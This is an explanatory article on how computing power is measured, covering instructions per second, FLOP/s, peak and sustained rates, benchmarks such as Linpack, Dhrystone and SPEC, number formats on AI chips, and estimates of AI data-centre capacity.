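# Measuring computing power across eras: IPS, FLOPS and what they show about AI progress

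## Instructions, floating-point operations and the units of computing speed

Computing power is the rate at which a machine carries out basic operations on numbers. Engineers in the 1940s counted additions per second, and their successors counted instructions per second (IPS), usually in millions (MIPS). From the 1970s, scientists who mainly did arithmetic on fractional numbers turned to floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The computer scientist David Kuck was counting these in "megaflops" by 1974. FLOP/s is now the usual unit for supercomputers and for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers use these counts to compare machines, estimate how much computing the world has and forecast the progress of AI. However, there is no fixed rule for converting one unit into another, because an addition, an instruction and a floating-point operation involve different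 work.

### What a processor does

A processor runs a program as a list of instructions. Each instruction is a small fixed command, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, storing a result, or jumping to another place in the list if some number is zero. The clock, an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate, times these steps. Each on-off repetition is a clock cycle, and a 1-gigahertz clock completes a billion cycles every second.

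Computers store numbers in two main forms. An integer is a whole number, held directly as a row of binary digits (bits). A floating-point number has a sign, a string of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, in which 6,250,000 becomes 6.25 × 10^6, except that computers nearly always use powers of two. The exponent allows a much wider range. A signed 64-bit integer can reach about 9 × 10^18, while the standard 64-bit floating-point number can reach about 10^308, though many values have to be rounded. The exponent also adds steps to arithmetic. To add 6.25 × 10^6 and 4 × 10^3, the circuit first shifts the smaller number to 0.004 × 10^6, then adds, then rounds the result to the digits it has room for. Until the late 1980s many computers had no circuits for this and did it slowly in software, which is one reason it was more natural to count instructions.

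Three stamps at 1.25 each and an envelope at 0.50 cost 3 × 1.25 + 0.50. To calculate this, a simple processor would load the 3, load the 1.25, multiply them, load the 0.50, add it, and store the answer, 4.25. Two of these six instructions, the multiplication and the addition, are floating-point operations. If every instruction takes one cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock, the calculation takes six billionths of a second. A processor that repeated it continuously would run at 1,000 MIPS and about 333 million FLOP/s.

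Real machines rarely execute exactly one instruction per cycle. ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, took 200 microseconds to do an addition, or 5,000 additions a second. People usually quote this figure as its speed. But multiplying two ten-digit numbers took 14 times as long as an addition, for a rate of 357 a second, and a long division could take 143 times as long, or about 35 a second.

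Modern chips do far more than one operation per cycle, because a single instruction can multiply or add many pairs of numbers at once and because each chip contains many processors, or cores, side by side. The arithmetic behind a supercomputer's headline speed is short:

peak rate = number of cores × clock cycles per second × operations per core per cycle

A Chinese machine called LineShine leads the June 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It has 13,789,440 cores, a clock speed of 1.55 gigahertz and a peak of about 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which works out to 128 floating-point operations per core in each cycle. Clock speed alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two machines is faster. LineShine's clock is only 15,500 times faster than ENIAC's, which ran at 100 kilohertz.

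### Rates and amounts

FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres per hour. FLOP, without the "per second", is an amount of work, like kilometres. To get from the rate to the amount one multiplies by time. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, which has 86,400 seconds, performs

10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

AI researchers sometimes use this quantity as a unit, called a petaflop/s-day. The distinction between rate and amount matters in AI because a chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while the computation used to train a model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well) is measured in total operations.

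The spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous. Some writers use it for a rate, with the S standing for "per second", and others use it as the plural of FLOP, for a count of operations. "Petaflop" has the same problem. The meaning is usually clear from context, but a reader who guesses wrong will be off by a factor equal to the number of seconds involved, which is about 32 million for a year.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is an amount of computation, which LineShine could complete in about 42 days at its peak rate. Misreading it as a rate of 10^25 operations per second would imply a computer 3.7 million times as fast as LineShine.

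### Peak, sustained and used

A machine's peak rate is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy in every cycle. The figure depends on which clock rate is used in the calculation. TOP500 uses the advertised rate, although some processors can run faster for a time.

A machine's sustained rate is the rate it reaches on a particular program, and no useful program reaches the peak rate. To compare machines, people use a benchmark, a fixed program that everyone runs. TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack, which solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Solving n equations takes roughly (2/3)n³ floating-point operations, so operators calculate the sustained rate by dividing that count by the run time. Ten million equations take about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine sustained 2.198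 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack, about 80% of its peak. At that rate, it would solve ten million equations in about five minutes.

Linpack makes high speeds easier to reach because it reuses each number many times once it has arrived from memory, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark whose patterns of memory use are closer to those of many scientific programs. LineShine reached 0.022 exaFLOP/s on HPCG, which was the best result of any machine on the list but less than 1% of LineShine's peak. Its speed can therefore be given as 2.736 exaFLOP/s (peak), 2.198 exaFLOP/s (Linpack) or 0.022 exaFLOP/s (HPCG).

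Ranking supercomputers by peak or by sustained speed can change which one comes first. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* lists a claimed peak of 2.821 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which is higher than LineShine's. But El Capitan sustained 1.809 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, 64% of that peak, and ranks second to LineShine.

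Owners also use less computing than their machines could sustain. ENIAC's vacuum tubes burned out so often in its early years that it stood idle about half the time. Personal computers go largely unused because people leave them switched off or use them to type. In 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik compiled notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including two estimates of how much of their capacity these machines used. The information scientists Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated 6–9%, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated 0.1–1% for home computers. The estimates are too far apart for either to be treated as precise, but both imply that more than 90% of the capacity was unused.

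AI data centres are much busier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts their average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. Power consumption is an imperfect measure of how much arithmetic the chips do, because a chip waiting for data still draws current. Companies also use these sites to run experiments, train models and answer customers' requests, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes the caveat that a whole site need not be working on a single training run.

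These losses multiply, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. A cluster with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s might sustain 40% of that rate on its program, run 70% of the time, and spend half of its running time on training. In a day, it would do about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP of training, about one-seventh of the 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP it would do if it trained at its peak rate all day.

### Prefixes and a scale of machines

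Computing speeds vary so widely that their units need prefixes, each a thousand times the last: mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). A speed that seems remote can become ordinary within a decade or so. In Naik's notes of 2014, the fastest supercomputer ran at 34 petaFLOP/s, and 1–100 exaFLOP/s was roughly the total computational activity of a large country. By June 2026, five individual supercomputers had reached one exaFLOP/s on Linpack.

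| Machine | Year | Speed | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | 5,000 additions per second | Peak, for one adding unit |
| IBM 7030 "Stretch" | 1961 | 1.2 MIPS | Quoted speed; varies with the mix of instructions |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 megaFLOP/s | Peak, 64-bit |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1 teraFLOP/s | Measured on Linpack, 64-bit |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1 petaFLOP/s | Measured on Linpack, 64-bit |
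| LineShine | 2026 | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | Measured on Linpack, 64-bit |
| Colossus 2 (AI data centre) | 2026 | 2.2 zettaFLOP/s | Peak, 8-bit, estimated from outside |

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity of any AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI puts that capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that the centre's chips have the combined peak rate of that many Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the peak rate of one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives Colossus 2 a peak rate of about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 76 minutes.

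The roughly thousandfold difference between Colossus 2 and LineShine in the last two rows comes partly from how their speeds are counted. Colossus 2's figure is a theoretical peak for operations on 8-bit numbers, while LineShine's is a measured speed on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. AI training can use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but need much less circuitry. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a data sheet for the chip, gives a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers but only 34 or 67 with 64-bit numbers, depending on which of the chip's circuits are used. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of H100s (it does not), its 64-bit peak would be between 14 and 27 times LineShine's. The table also uses "machine" loosely. LineShine's processors share one network and can all work on one problem, while Epoch AI's definition of a data centre includes buildings up to about 10 kilometres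 apart, whether or not a network joins them.

### Why AI forecasters count computing power

Outsiders can estimate an AI company's computing power, attach an error range and follow it over time, because it requires chips that somebody manufactures and sells, buildings that show up in satellite images, and electricity and cooling that often need a permit. Forecasters would prefer to know what the company has discovered, what data it holds and what it plans to train next, but companies keep most of that private. Estimates of computing power are still useful for forecasting because more capacity at one site makes it easier to train more capable models.

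Epoch AI makes such estimates for data centres. Its researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite pictures, then count the cooling units around the buildings and the fans on each unit. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers can draw. They infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's consumption, and they then multiply that number by the peak rate of one chip. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity.

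Other sites have been harder to estimate. The first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for its size, and the researchers later found that they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures for a site's computing power supply, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also estimates that, as of December 2026, its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Who uses a site, and for what, is often secret. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 40% error shifts the date of a milestone by three or four months, so it matters less for the trend than it would for a measurement of one machine.

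The Top500 list of supercomputers, an older public record, leaves out most of this growth. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* attributes this to AI companies buying up the chips and memory that new supercomputers would have used.

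## Instructions per second and why the measure misleads

A processor's speed in MIPS depends on how fast its clock runs and how many clock cycles each instruction takes. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula for it:

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10^6)

Dividing the clock rate, in cycles per second, by the cycles per instruction gives instructions per second, and the 10^6 turns that into millions. Some instructions take many more cycles than others, so for a whole program the cycles per instruction are an average. The formula leaves out how many instructions the program needs, which matters just as much for how long it takes:

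time = number of instructions × cycles per instruction / clock rate

Suppose two machines run the same program, each with its own translation of it into instructions.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 100 MHz | 100 MHz |
| Cycles per instruction | 2 | 1.25 |
| Speed | 50 MIPS | 80 MIPS |
| Instructions needed | 100 million | 200 million |
| Time | 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

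Machine B's MIPS figure is 60% higher, but it takes 25% longer to finish.

### Why the counts differ

Every type of processor has an instruction set, the list of commands its circuits can carry out. According to Nordhaus, a complex instruction set has 200 to 400 instructions and a reduced one has 30 to 50. A complex machine may need only one instruction to add two numbers held in memory and store the result, while a reduced machine typically needs four: two loads, an addition and a store. If both take the same time, the reduced machine has run at four times the MIPS for the same work.

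Computers with reduced instruction sets were often faster in practice because simple instructions take fewer cycles, but MIPS exaggerated their lead. An exercise in the textbook supplement *Using Hardware Independent Metrics* compares a simple processor with a VAX, a complex-instruction computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The simple processor runs the program five times as fast and executes 1.5 times as many instructions, so its MIPS figure is 7.5 times the VAX's.

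Word length, the number of bits a machine handles at once, has a similar effect. Some of the earliest computers had 16-bit words. Such a machine needs at least four additions to add two 64-bit numbers, while a 64-bit machine needs one.

Even on a single machine, the number of instructions executed per second depends on the mix of instructions. *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780*, published in 1984 by Emer and Clark, two engineers at Digital, reported where the machine spent its time. A counter recorded every step of the processor's internal control program for about an hour on each of five workloads, two from engineers' everyday use and three from simulated groups of 32 to 40 users. The following figures exclude the cycles for decoding an instruction and fetching its operands. Simple instructions such as moves, additions and jumps made up 84% of those executed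 and took just over one cycle each. Floating-point instructions and integer multiplications and divisions averaged about 8 cycles, procedure calls and returns 45, and instructions on strings of text 117. A program that handles a lot of text can therefore have a low MIPS figure even though each of its instructions does a lot of work.

Memory slows processors further. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data close to the processor. When data was not in the VAX's cache, the processor waited at least six cycles. Emer and Clark found that the average instruction took 10.6 cycles, including about 2.1 cycles of waiting for data or instructions to move to or from memory. A program whose data does not fit in the cache waits longer, which lowers its MIPS figure.

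A processor's MIPS figure also leaves out time spent waiting for disks and other input and output, and it can include instructions run while the machine is idle. When the VAX had nothing to do, its operating system ran an instruction that repeatedly jumped back to itself. Emer and Clark excluded this loop from their counts because it would have distorted the averages.

Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, can make a program run faster while lowering the machine's MIPS rating. Suppose a better compiler removes 40 million one-cycle instructions from Machine A's program. The program now has 60 million instructions and takes 1.6 seconds instead of 2. But the remaining instructions take longer on average, so the machine's rating falls from 50 to 37.5 MIPS.

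### The VAX as a unit

Digital's 1978 VAX-11/780 became the industry's standard "1 MIPS" machine, but it executed only about 470,000 instructions per second. Emer and Clark give its cycle time as 200 nanoseconds, or 5 million cycles per second, and each instruction took 10.6 cycles on average.

The usual explanation is that the VAX did about as much work as an IBM mainframe that actually ran at 1 MIPS. Antonio, a contributor to a mailing list about old computers, identifies the mainframe as the System/370-158 because the two machines had similar scores on the Dhrystone benchmark. Those scores are weak evidence for how the label arose, because Dhrystone appeared only in 1984, and Antonio admits never having worked out the label's origin.

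Once the label was established, engineers used the VAX as a unit. Manufacturers were soon rating microprocessors against a machine whose processor cabinet weighed 500 kilograms (Henning, 2021, *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*). A rating of 10 "VAX MIPS" meant 10 times the speed of a VAX-11/780, however many instructions the machine executed (Slater, 1992, *The Trouble with Benchmarks*). Slater considered this only a small improvement on "native" MIPS, the literal count of instructions per second, because a machine could be 10 times as fast as a VAX on one program and 6 times as fast on another.

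Native MIPS became popular again in the early 1990s, when processors began to start several instructions in the same cycle. The SuperSPARC chip could start three, which gave it a peak of 120 MIPS at 40 MHz. Slater warned that such a chip is not three times as fast as one that starts a single instruction per cycle, because instructions often have to wait for one another's results.

### Whetstone and Dhrystone

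Measuring how fast a computer completes a fixed task, rather than how many instructions it executes per second, avoids some of these problems. Whetstone, an early benchmark of this kind, grew out of a survey of real programs. In the late 1960s Brian Wichmann, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, modified software that ran programs written in Algol so that it counted each type of operation. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering, reports that he collected data from 949 programs at the laboratory and at Oxford University. Wichmann (1970), in *Some Statistics from ALGOL Programs*, used the counts to devise a typical mix of operations and ran it on 18 Algol systems. Curnow and Wichmann (1976), in *A synthetic benchmark*, then presented the Whetstone program as a test of processors for scientific work.

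*Lies, damned lies*, a technical note on benchmarks, equates one run of the Whetstone benchmark with about a million "Whetstone instructions". These are instructions for the imaginary machine of Wichmann's Algol software, so the count does not depend on the real machine's instruction set. A computer that completes ten runs in five seconds runs at about 2 million Whetstone instructions per second. The benchmark also includes integer arithmetic, procedure calls and array lookups, so this speed is not a FLOP/s figure.

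Reinhold Weicker, an engineer at Siemens, published Dhrystone in 1984 to test integer and text operations. Its score is the number of times per second that a machine completes the main loop. Dividing this score by 1,757 gives "MIPS" without counting any instructions. Barber's *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited* (1992) traces the divisor to a group at Intergraph, who measured 1,757 loops per second on a VAX-11/780 in about 1985. The chip designer ARM (2002) gives the example of an "80 MIPS" processor, which completes 140,560 loops per second, 80 times as many as the VAX.

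Dhrystone's weakness is its small size. Version 1.1 has only about 300 lines and reads no input, so a compiler can work out much of it in advance. Barber, who ran a compiler company, described how one of its compilers did this. It removed the calls to the program's 11 short subroutines by copying each subroutine into the places that called it. It then replaced variables with their known values and wrote out repeated steps in full so the machine no longer had to count them. Each pass through the loop took 680 instructions with light optimisation and 297 with full optimisation. If the average instruction takes as long as before, the same processor's score rises by a factor of 2.3. The divisor stays at 1,757, a figure from a much weaker compiler. Barber noted that a perfect compiler could, in principle, reduce the loop to no instructions.

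Something similar had already happened to other tests. Henning describes a computer maker's 1985 performance summary in which two benchmarks took zero seconds because the compiler had detected that their code did nothing useful and removed it.

The programming language also affects the score. Weicker (1989), in *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, found that on a later VAX the C version spent 23% of its time copying and comparing strings of text, against 10% for the Pascal version. Texas Instruments' *Dhrystone* points out that cache size can matter too, since results change radically once a small cache becomes large enough to hold the main loop.

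In 1988 Weicker released a second version of Dhrystone that was harder for compilers to shorten, and *Dhrystone Benchmark* (Weicker, 1988) set out rules for measuring with it. Slater complained four years later that many companies still quoted version 1.1 because it gave bigger numbers. Weicker asked Aburto, who collected Dhrystone results, to add a warning that relying on MIPS figures from version 1.1 "can be hazardous to your professional health". Some manufacturers were more careful. MIPS Computer Systems, for example, had a machine that was 13 to 14 times as fast as a VAX on Dhrystone and another small test. The company rated it at only 10 VAX MIPS because it expected customers to see smaller gains on larger programs.

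Barber rejected the charge that compilers were cheating. The techniques that shortened Dhrystone also speed up ordinary software, and in Barber's view the real error was to credit the processor alone with a score that also depended on the compiler. As a compiler seller, Barber had an obvious interest in saying so, but also had measurements from 20 larger programs, most of them real applications. Compared with light optimisation, full optimisation improved their performance by 15% to 327%, and by more than 50% in 18 of the 20. So replacing toy programs with real ones makes a test more representative, but its results still depend on the compiler.

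### How SPEC builds a score

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation founded in 1988, based its tests on real programs. Its first suite, in 1989, had ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. According to Henning, SPEC also controlled the source code, checked that the programs produced acceptable answers and had other members review the results it published.

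A SPEC score starts with a ratio for each program:

ratio = time on the reference machine / time on the machine under test

The score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a history of the suites, works through the 1992 integer test for an IBM workstation. The reference machine was again the VAX-11/780, which took 5,460 seconds to run the compiler program. The IBM took 413, for a ratio of 13.2. Its ratios for the other five programs were 14.0, 15.6, 16.0, 19.7 and 28.9. The product of all six is about 26.3 million, and the sixth root of that is 17.24, so the workstation was about 17 times as fast as a VAX at this kind of work.

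With a geometric mean, the choice of reference machine does not affect comparisons between other machines. If the VAX had taken twice as long on one of the six programs, every machine's ratio for that program would have doubled and every score would have risen by the same 12%. The mean also gives each program equal weight, which is convenient but arbitrary. Nordhaus objects that the weights are unrelated to the economic importance of the work.

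Equal weights also let a single program distort a score. One of the six floating-point programs in the 1989 suite, matrix300, used tables of numbers too large for a workstation's cache. Kuck & Associates, a software company, found a way to rearrange such programs to finish with one block of data before fetching the next. Slater reports that this made matrix300 up to ten times as fast on some machines. A tenfold gain on one program out of six raises the score by 47% if the other five run no faster.

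SPEC dropped the matrix300 benchmark from its 1992 suite. IBM's best system had scored 160.9 on the old floating-point test but scored 93.6 on the new one, with the same hardware and reference machine. IBM's press releases highlighted a 1989 figure.

SPEC has continued to revise its suites, partly because computers outgrow them and people begin to use computers for other things. It has also changed the reference machine, from a VAX set at 1 in the 1992 suite to a SPARCstation 10/40 set at 1 in 1995 and a Sun Ultra 5/10 set at 100 in 2000. A score therefore means little without the year of its suite, and linking scores over decades takes further assumptions.

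SPEC (2026) released its latest suite in May, with 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 suite. The new benchmarks include a chess program, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. The new reference machine, a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019, is faster than the old one, so a computer tested on both suites normally scores lower on the new one. SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between the suites, because the programs, data and rules all differ.

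SPEC also publishes separate scores for speed and throughput. The tester runs one copy of each program for a speed score and several copies at once for a throughput score. For throughput, SPEC divides the reference machine's time by the tested machine's time and multiplies the result by the number of copies. In SPEC's example, the reference machine takes 638 seconds to run one copy of a program that plays the board game Othello, and another machine runs four copies in 294.95 seconds. The second machine's throughput ratio is 4 × 638 / 294.95, or 8.65, although it finishes a job only about twice as fast.

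No single score can capture how differently the programs behave. In *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor*, three AMD engineers (Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya, 2026) ran the new suite on one of their company's server chips. Some programs jumped between instructions so often that the chip could not easily predict quickly enough where they would go next. Others calculated efficiently alone but slowed down when sharing a processor core. A third group was short of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from memory, even with only one copy running.

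### Where instructions per second still work

Within one processor family, MIPS can be a fair measure. If two models run the same translated program on the same data, they execute essentially the same number of instructions, so the model with the higher MIPS figure finishes proportionally sooner. Suppose a new model of Machine A takes 1.25 cycles per instruction instead of 2. It runs at 80 MIPS, the same as Machine B, but it still needs only 100 million instructions and finishes in 1.25 seconds. Its MIPS figure and its speed on the program have both risen by 60%.

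Dhrystone is also still used for small processors built into other devices. ARM describes dividing Dhrystone MIPS by the clock rate in megahertz to compare processors that run at different clock rates. Researchers have also used Dhrystone MIPS to estimate the world's total computing capacity.

For older computers, instruction or operation rates are often almost the only performance data available. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) draws on a list that Edward Lias published in 1980, which gives speeds for 237 systems in thousands of operations per second. Lias calculated these speeds by weighting the times of different instructions. According to Nordhaus, the most careful studies of this kind took their weights from computer centres' records of how often each instruction ran. Nordhaus uses instruction or operation rates as one of the measures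 for machines from 1944 to the 1980s. Errors as large as the VAX's factor of two matter less over such a period, because on Nordhaus's index the median computer of the 1970s was about 630 times as powerful as that of the 1950s.

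## Floating-point rates and how number format changes them

Multiplying two numbers is the same operation on any machine, so FLOP/s does not depend on the instruction set as MIPS does. The rate still varies with the number format, which defines how many bits represent each number and what those bits stand for, so an H100's peak rate is much higher with 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones.

### Calculating a peak rate

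The formula for a supercomputer's peak rate also works for a single AI chip, with arithmetic units in place of cores. An ordinary unit usually counts for two operations per cycle, because most units can do a fused multiply-add, which calculates a × b + c in one step, and manufacturers count this as two operations. The sum for the stamps and the envelope, 3 × 1.25 + 0.50, is a single fused multiply-add. A program that only adds doesn't use the multipliers, so it can reach at most half the peak rate.

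The SXM version of the H100, which fits a purpose-built server board, has 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, gives a clock rate of 1.98 gigahertz, so the peak is

16,896 × 2 × 1.98 × 10^9 ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s,

or 67 teraFLOP/s. The A100, Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, has 6,912 such units at 1.41 gigahertz, which gives 19.5 teraFLOP/s.

The manufacturer has some freedom in choosing the clock rate. Nvidia (2022) first estimated the H100's 32-bit peak at 60 teraFLOP/s, which corresponds to a clock rate of about 1.78 gigahertz. Shortly before launch, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU Specs Updated* reported that the figure had risen to 67 teraFLOP/s. The increase came entirely from a faster clock, since the number of arithmetic units had not changed.

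### Range, accuracy and the cost of a bit

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between the exponent and the fraction, which holds the significant digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give greater accuracy. The last column of this table shows the value each format stores for 1.1, which no binary format can represent exactly.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Stored value of 1.1 |
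|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1, 11, 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 1.10000000000000009 |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.10000002 |
| TF32 | 1, 8, 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.0996 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1016 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1.0996 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 127 | 1 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |

TF32 has only 19 bits, despite its name. Programs store the numbers in 32 bits, and the chip ignores 13 of them when it multiplies. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits of the fraction cut off, so it keeps the full range but loses precision. INT8 has no exponent, so data sheets give its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) instead of TFLOPS.

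FP4 can hold only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make the format usable, software stores a group of numbers with one shared multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.01, the numbers 0.010, 0.021 and 0.058 are stored as 1, 2 and 6.

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry for the same reason that short numbers are easier to multiply by hand. In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, including a leading 1 that it does not store, so a multiplication involves 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of digits. BF16 has 8 significant digits, which gives 64 pairs, and the E4M3 version of FP8 has 4, which gives 16.

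Chip designers usually settle for doubling the speed when they halve the bits, although this count alone suggests a larger gain. The wires that bring numbers to the arithmetic circuits can carry only twice as many half-size numbers. The circuits that add up the products also do not shrink in proportion. According to Nvidia, the H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 16 or 32 bits, which limits the build-up of rounding errors.

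### Matrix units and sparse figures

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds. Ordinary units would fetch two numbers for each, or 128 in total, although the matrices contain only 32. A circuit that takes in both matrices at once can fetch each number once and use it four times, and larger blocks save even more. Nvidia introduced its circuits for this, called "tensor cores", with the V100 in 2017.

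An H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which can do 512 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per cycle. Lockwood, whose website collects specifications of AI chips and supercomputers, lists a 16-bit peak of 989.4 teraFLOP/s for the tensor cores and 133.8 for the chip's ordinary units. The tensor cores are therefore 7.4 times as fast at the same number of bits, but only programs that multiply matrices benefit from them. The 989.4 figure implies a clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz, and two peak rates for the same chip can assume different clock rates.

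Nvidia's advertised rates for these circuits are often doubled again because they assume "sparsity", meaning that two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. The chip can then skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. With an ordinary, or dense, matrix, the chip runs at half the advertised rate. To get the speed-up, developers have to force half of a model's weights (its internal numbers) to zero, which can make the model less accurate.

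The advertised figures in the following table come from Nvidia's specification for the H100 SXM, with those that assume sparsity halved. All rates are in teraFLOP/s.

| Format | Circuits | Advertised | Dense | Dense rate relative to ordinary FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Ordinary | 34 | 34 | 1 |
| FP64 | Tensor cores | 67 | 67 | 2 |
| FP32 | Ordinary | 67 | 67 | 2 |
| BF16 | Tensor cores | 1,979 | 989 | 29 |
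| FP8 | Tensor cores | 3,958 | 1,979 | 58 |

In the last row, halving the number of bits three times, from 64 to 8, accounts for a factor of 8, and the tensor cores account for the remaining factor of about 7.

Experienced writers confuse dense and sparse rates. Epoch AI describes the H100 as 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, which matches the sparse INT8 rate. The dense INT8 rate is 30 times the FP32 rate. *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, from The Chip Letter, estimated how much 550,000 H100s, Nvidia's expected shipments for 2023, would add to the world's computing power. In FP64, they came to about 14 exaFLOP/s, roughly half its estimate for existing public clouds. In what it called FP32, they came to about 400 exaFLOP/s, eight times the existing total. But the rate it used, 756 teraFLOP/s per chip, was the sparse TF32 rate of a slower version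 of the H100. The dense rate would have halved the result to about 200 exaFLOP/s.

On newer chips, halving the number of bits does not always double the speed. The dense peak of Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, does double at each step, from about 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16 to 4.5 in FP8 and 9 in FP4. Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, triples its speed from about 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 to 15 in FP4. Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra's FP32 rate as 80 teraFLOP/s, but its FP64 rate is only about 1.3, far below the H100's. The ratios between formats depend on how a company divides the chip's area among its customers' needs, and Nvidia designed Blackwell Ultra for AI.

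### Linpack, HPCG and HPL-MxP

Linpack, the 64-bit benchmark that TOP500 has used since 1993, solves a system of simultaneous equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, repeats this until one equation has a single unknown left, and then works backwards to find the rest. The program does these subtractions in large blocks as matrix multiplications, which lets it reuse each number many times.

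HPCG solves a kind of equation common in science, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. In a simulation of heat spreading through metal, for example, each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so its equation has few non-zero coefficients. The program starts from a guess and improves it over many passes. In each pass it reads every non-zero coefficient from memory and does little more than one multiply-add with it, so the arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data.

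HPL-MxP tests how much faster a machine can solve Linpack's kind of problem if it does most of the work with fewer bits. As Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe it, the program first eliminates the unknowns in low precision, then refines the answer. The equation 3x = 1 shows how refinement works. Suppose the fast, inaccurate step gives 0.33 for one-third:

1. The first answer is 0.33. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 short.
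2. The correction is 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033, which makes the answer 0.3333. This is 0.0001 short.
3. The next correction is 0.000033, which makes the answer 0.333333.

Each pass adds two correct digits, even though the program never calculates one-third more accurately than 0.33. It only has to calculate the shortfall accurately. For ten million equations, that takes about 2 × 10^14 operations per pass, compared with about 6.7 × 10^20 for the elimination.

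TOP500's June 2026 results show how far the three benchmarks diverge. All results are in petaFLOP/s, and the top ten did not change in the November list.

| Machine | Linpack | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.8 | 3,300 |

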